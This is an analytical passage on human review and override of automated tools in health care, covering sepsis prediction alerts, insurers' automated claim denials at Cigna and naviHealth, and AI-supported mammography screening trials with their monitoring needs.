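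*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert about a painkiller made an override more likely. Clinicians may have been fatigued, or the alerts may have kept firing for refills of a drug the patient already tolerated. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a clearer fault, in which an alert meant for hospital admissions fired when outpatient clinic staff opened the patient's record.

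Hospitals can also make some alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at a specialist hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders about 1%. The hospital used its strictest level for problems such as contraindications, so the prescriptions differed as well as the alerts. A high interception rate also doesn't show that every stopped prescription was wrong. In the trial of a warfarin alert that was almost impossible to override, the alert blocked some appropriate prescriptions and patients were harmed.

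### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

A predictor can produce useless alerts because it performs worse in practice than its developer expected. Epic developed its first sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals then adopted it. The model had already performed badly at the University of Michigan when the university paused it during the pandemic.

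Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores for 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan the figure was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the results were:

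| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of the patients it flagged didn't have it, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right seven times in eight. Sepsis is dangerous enough that checking eight patients to find one case might still be worthwhile. But clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183 of the patients the model identified, or one for every 38 flagged. If each check takes 15 minutes, finding one such patient takes more than nine hours.

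Dismissing false alerts also does not help the 1,709 patients who had no alert. Clinicians had to suspect sepsis in those patients without being prompted, and automation bias could make them less likely to do so.

Epic's figures differ from Michigan's for several reasons. As the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team removed scores from after a clinician had stepped in, which is a harder but fairer test for a tool meant to give early warning.

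Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The drop therefore reflects both a stricter test and a new hospital, and the study can't separate their effects. Other external validations produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the model's performance evidently depended on where and how people tested it.

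Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce them, but the model would also miss more than the 67% of patients with sepsis that it already missed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. At a threshold that found 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

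The burden of alerts is still high. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours, partly because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes and can flag the same one repeatedly. The score at which the model detected 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

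In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham hospitals, so its scores couldn't influence treatment. At a threshold that found 82% of cases, staff would have had to check about nine patients for each true case. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three accepted definitions of sepsis.

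Neither 2026 study measured whether the model saves lives. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations used the improved version and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

An insurer's doctor has less information about each patient than a nurse at the bedside, and often has many more cases. American insurers process over five billion claims a year. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

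In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled that duty. Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx, of the diagnoses it accepts as grounds for each test or procedure. Software compares a claim's codes with the list and classifies the treatment as unnecessary if they don't match. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

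Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each request.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the patients. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled Cigna based on information that was already in his medical record.

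Cost explains why nobody opened the claim file. Former executives said that a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A real review would have cost more than it saved. Before PxDx, Cigna paid small claims without reading them, and the list let it deny them the same way. In one document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

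Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said patients had already received the care in question. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, including claims for unneeded or harmful care. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims Cigna approved through the system.

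Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that the judge agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

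The two sides are still gathering evidence. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, they reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to question Cigna's last corporate witness on 13 to 15 October 2026 and to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2-second average comes from documents that journalists saw, and no court has yet decided whether the reviews broke the law.

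### naviHealth and the predicted length of stay

The dispute over naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, concerns care that patients were still receiving. The subsidiary's software, nH Predict, predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lawsuit that followed.

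Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used automated predictions to cut off care although it knew that patients who appealed usually won.

Internal documents reportedly set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly ever override the prediction. If it applied to an average, an employee who gave a frail patient an extra week would have had to cut a week from other patients' stays. Either way, an employee who saw a reason for a longer stay, like Meehl's broken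 leg, risked discipline for acting on it.

The most quoted figure in the case is an "error rate" of 90%. According to the complaint, patients won about 90% of appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Known reversals therefore amount to about 0.18% of denials, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the other denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials is probably below 90%.

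Broader figures are more informative but have the same gap. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's insurance for older people, denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the plans reversed at least 9.6% of all denials. Federal investigators found that plans overturned 97% of appealed denials for nursing-home stays that naviHealth had handled. NFP, an insurance broker, also cites a US Senate committee report that linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of this kind of care.

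UnitedHealth has said that the lawsuit has no merit and that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care but doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and for failing to deal with members in good faith, without deciding whether the allegations are true. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the case as unresolved. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

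### What the laws ask of a reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law also bars insurers from using software that bases its decisions solely on data about a group, which is roughly what the families accuse naviHealth of doing.

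Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Signing 50 denials at once would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

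State laws have limited reach because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage and largely exempt employers' self-funded plans from state insurance law. Federal guidance from February 2024 directly addresses the naviHealth dispute. Under it, a Medicare Advantage plan may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end care based on the prediction alone.

None of these rules sets a minimum time per review, a maximum number of cases per doctor or a catch rate. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when Cigna's doctors were averaging 1.2 seconds per claim, and a former state insurance commissioner told ProPublica that it was hard to see how a review that short could comply. The new laws specify more clearly what the reviewer must consider, but a regulator still has to prove that a doctor who signed a denial didn't consider it.

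A minimum review time would be easy to check, but a doctor could evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else. It would also change which claims insurers dispute. If a proper review costs $300 and the average claim is worth $135, an insurer would save money by paying the claim instead of reviewing it. Patients like van Terheyden would benefit, but premiums would have to cover more unnecessary tests.

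Measuring the reviewers' errors would be more useful. An insurer could send a random sample of unappealed denials to outside doctors, who would read the full records. Checking 400 at half an hour each would take 200 hours and give an estimate of the share of denials that were wrong, which appeals can't provide. California's law requires insurers to review their software's performance and results periodically but doesn't say how, and a test like this would fit that requirement.

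## Screening trials that reduce human reading

A breast screening programme eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, whereas an insurer rarely learns which of the patients it refused needed the care. The missed tumours grow until someone notices them, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a clear result and the next screening an interval cancer. These cases reduce the problem of selective labels, because the programme learns of cancers in women it sent home as well as in those it called back.

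Screening also lets researchers vary the amount of human review. In organised European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and a further discussion usually settles disagreements (*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, 2026). A trial can therefore remove one reading and still have a person look at every image.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of errors, however. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%). They found none in the other 82, so another human reader would probably not have helped in those cases.

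### MASAI: one reader for most women

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group worked:

1. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
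2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but readers had instructions to show the marks only after looking at the image themselves.
4. The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and readers were to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

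A radiologist still read every image, but about 92% of the women in the AI group did not have a second reader, who might have overruled the first.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
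| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. If a reading takes a minute, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken about 800 hours, or half a year of one radiologist's work. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the examinations that still had two readers were the suspicious ones, which tend to take longer.

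A later analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. They did not show that interval cancers fell. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

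The evidence for the gain in detection is stronger, but its benefit is less clear. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, or cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began. None of the additional cancers in the ducts was of the lowest grade, so needless treatment is less of a concern, though still possible.

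MASAI also made two changes at once, removing one reader and giving the remaining one a risk score and marks on the image. The results support the two changes together, but they don't show that the second reader contributed nothing. To measure the second reader's contribution, a trial would need a third group in which two radiologists read every image with the software's help. If that group found still more cancers, a programme could work out how much extra reading time each additional cancer required.

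### What the radiologists in MASAI overrode

The software put 655 examinations in its riskiest category. Radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of these women but recalled only 38.9%, overriding the software about 400 times. Hernström and colleagues regard these overrides as essential to keeping false alarms down, and the nearly equal numbers of healthy women recalled in the two groups support this view. The recall figures alone can't show how many of the roughly 400 women who weren't recalled had cancer.

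Showing readers a low score was meant to make them less suspicious. Cancer is rarer among low-scoring women, so a reader who knows the score should raise fewer false alarms. This is sensible when the score is right, but a wrong score can lead to the automation bias that radiologists showed in the laboratory. Most women had no second reader to correct the resulting error.

Radiologists also knew about symptoms that women reported, such as a lump, which the image didn't record. In the AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms. A reported lump is close to Meehl's broken leg, because it can justify further tests whatever the mammogram looks like. A programme that stops using readers for low-risk images therefore needs another way to act on reported symptoms. A rule that sends every woman with symptoms to a doctor would meet most of that need.

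### PRAIM: software that marks normal images

Germany's PRAIM study kept two readers but used software to direct their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" alert that prompted radiologists to look again if they judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious.

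In PRAIM, AI did not replace any human readers, but radiologists spent less time on images it tagged as normal, averaging 39 seconds compared with 67 seconds on the rest. After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and slightly fewer recalls.

PRAIM was an observational study, and its groups were badly unbalanced at first. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the normal-tagged images in it, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis to correct for this and found little remaining bias when they checked. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI for the overall gain, but it has unusually detailed figures on overrides.

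The safety net raised alerts for 2,233 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up over two or three years can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

Overriding the normal tag was far less productive. Among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer. If each examination was read twice at 39 seconds per reading, the readings took about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found.

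More alert readers might have found more than those 20 cancers. In the control group, where neither reader used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 images that the software had classed as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. Automation bias could explain this gap, since the tag encourages a quick look, but the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which images to read with the viewer.

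### Normal reports without a reader

Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if the software's normal tags had been final. Readers would not have found the cancers in those 20 women, but reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have been 15% below the control group's. Detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, almost the same as the 17.6% when readers could override the tags.

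The comparison makes automation look slightly better than it is, because most of the gain in detection comes from the safety net, which a programme can use without removing any human readers. A fairer comparison weighs 20 cancers against 1,885 false alarms and 3,400 hours of reading. A programme with plenty of radiologists might accept that trade-off, but one with a long waiting list could find more cancers by spending the same hours on women it hasn't yet screened.

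A regulatory certificate from September 2026 lets Vara's software issue reports on normal screening mammograms in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). The article is from a small trade news site and gives little detail. Such a certificate allows a company to sell a function, but a national programme that requires two readers, as Germany's did during PRAIM, would have to change its rules before using it.

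Automated reading of chest X-rays is further along. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes ChestLink, which reports and signs off adult chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and sends the rest to a radiologist. Its developer, Oxipit, estimates that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in 2026. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* repeats the company's statement that ChestLink holds a European certificate for autonomous use.

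A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year would therefore have 15,000 to 40,000 that no radiologist reads. The argument for leaving them unread depends on how rarely such images show disease. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of chest X-rays with an abnormality at 1% to 20% in published reports, a range so wide that a result from one hospital is weak evidence about another. Oxipit first runs the software on a customer's past X-rays and reports to show how it would have performed there. But this test comes from the vendor and can't include faults that haven't happened yet.

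In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a human reader. It examines photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no recommendation. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

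Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The system refers about 171 people to a specialist, 87 of whom have it, and the specialist can overrule the other 84 referrals. The system wrongly clears the remaining 13 patients with the disease, and no specialist can correct those errors until the patients' next test. A perfect specialist would have caught all 13, but many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative to the software is often no examination at all.

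Other designs keep more of the human check. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and the software all read each mammogram, so the researchers could compare different ways of reading on the same women. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. Every woman in the study still had two human readers, but a programme that adopted this pairing would leave each woman with one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the British GEMINI study, tested software as an extra check. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and if they cleared a woman whom the software would have recalled, senior readers looked again. This design preserves every chance for a human override, but it can only add to the reading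 work.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to override

All of these designs rely on the remaining readers staying as good as they were. Bainbridge predicted that people who stop practising a task become worse at taking it over, and a 2025 study of colonoscopy seemed to find this happening within months.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors there did some colonoscopies with the software and some without it, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4%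 of 648.

A six-point fall is large, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study compared two periods, and the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may therefore have been more rushed in the second period or seen patients at lower risk. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it in the first period. AI usually raises detection in trials, so this suggests that patients or working conditions had also changed.

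Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompt and watched less closely when it was off, which would need a different and perhaps easier remedy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning doctors, rather than examinations, to a year with or without AI and then testing them all unaided.

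The study gives reason to measure radiologists' unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that this performance declines. A screening programme could measure it with little extra work by hiding the scores and marks for a small random share of each radiologist's readings and tracking the results over time. A second reader could check those readings as a safeguard.

### Faults and groups too rare to affect a trial

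A trial measures average performance under the conditions it ran in. MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. According to outside commentary in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience. PRAIM covered five makes of machine, so its average is more general, but it doesn't show what happens when one of them goes wrong.

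If a scanner fault had spoiled the scores of one in 1,000 examinations in MASAI's AI group, it would have affected 53 women. At the trial's overall cancer rate, fewer than one of them would be expected to have cancer, so the software could have failed on all of their images without changing the result. The same problem arises with small groups of women even when the equipment works. MASAI included 113 women with a moderate hereditary risk of breast cancer, and screening found no cancers among them, so the trial doesn't show how well the method works for such women.

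In the MASAI trial, two radiologists read the images as usual when the software crashed and gave no score, which happened for 342 women. This rule doesn't cover faults that produce a plausible but wrong score.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service. The software found more cancers than the first human reader did, and using it in place of the second reader cut reading time by 32% in a simulation. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it influence anyone's care, and found a distribution shift that the old data hadn't revealed. They had to recalibrate the threshold at which the software flags an image as suspicious.

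Updates can also change which mammograms get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but a programme that installs it is no longer using quite the system that the trial tested. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM.

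### Monitoring after the trial

Monitoring the scores can be the quickest way to detect a fault. In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations got a score of 10, so a site that screens 200 women a day should see about 72 such scores in five days. If a fault halved the rate, the site would see about 36, far too few to be chance, and could investigate within a week instead of waiting two years for interval cancers. The site should count separately for each machine, because an average over ten machines could hide one bad one, and restart the comparison after every software update.

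Score counts would miss a fault that gives high scores to the wrong women while leaving the total unchanged. Random re-reading, the method described earlier for finding new faults, can catch some of these faults if the readers don't know the score. In a programme that clears normal images automatically, a few hundred re-readings would be enough to expose software that was clearing women at random. About six in every 1,000 cleared images would then show a cancer, as in PRAIM's whole population, so 500 re-readings would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

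The same sample couldn't measure the ordinary rate of missed cancers. PRAIM's readers without the AI viewer found only one cancer in about 4,300 images that the software classified as normal, so several thousand re-readings might find none. To measure that rate, a programme has to link its records to the cancer registry and wait for results. It also has to choose which groups to follow separately, such as women with implants or a hereditary risk, and it can keep two readers for them until it has enough results. These groups are small, so this adds little work.

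Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on it. The obvious system-level override is to return to double reading until engineers find the fault. But a programme that reads 44.2% fewer images and cuts its staff to match would immediately need 79% more readings from radiologists, who were already scarce. To keep this option, the programme has to retain some of the radiologists whose time the software saved and give them other work that can be postponed.
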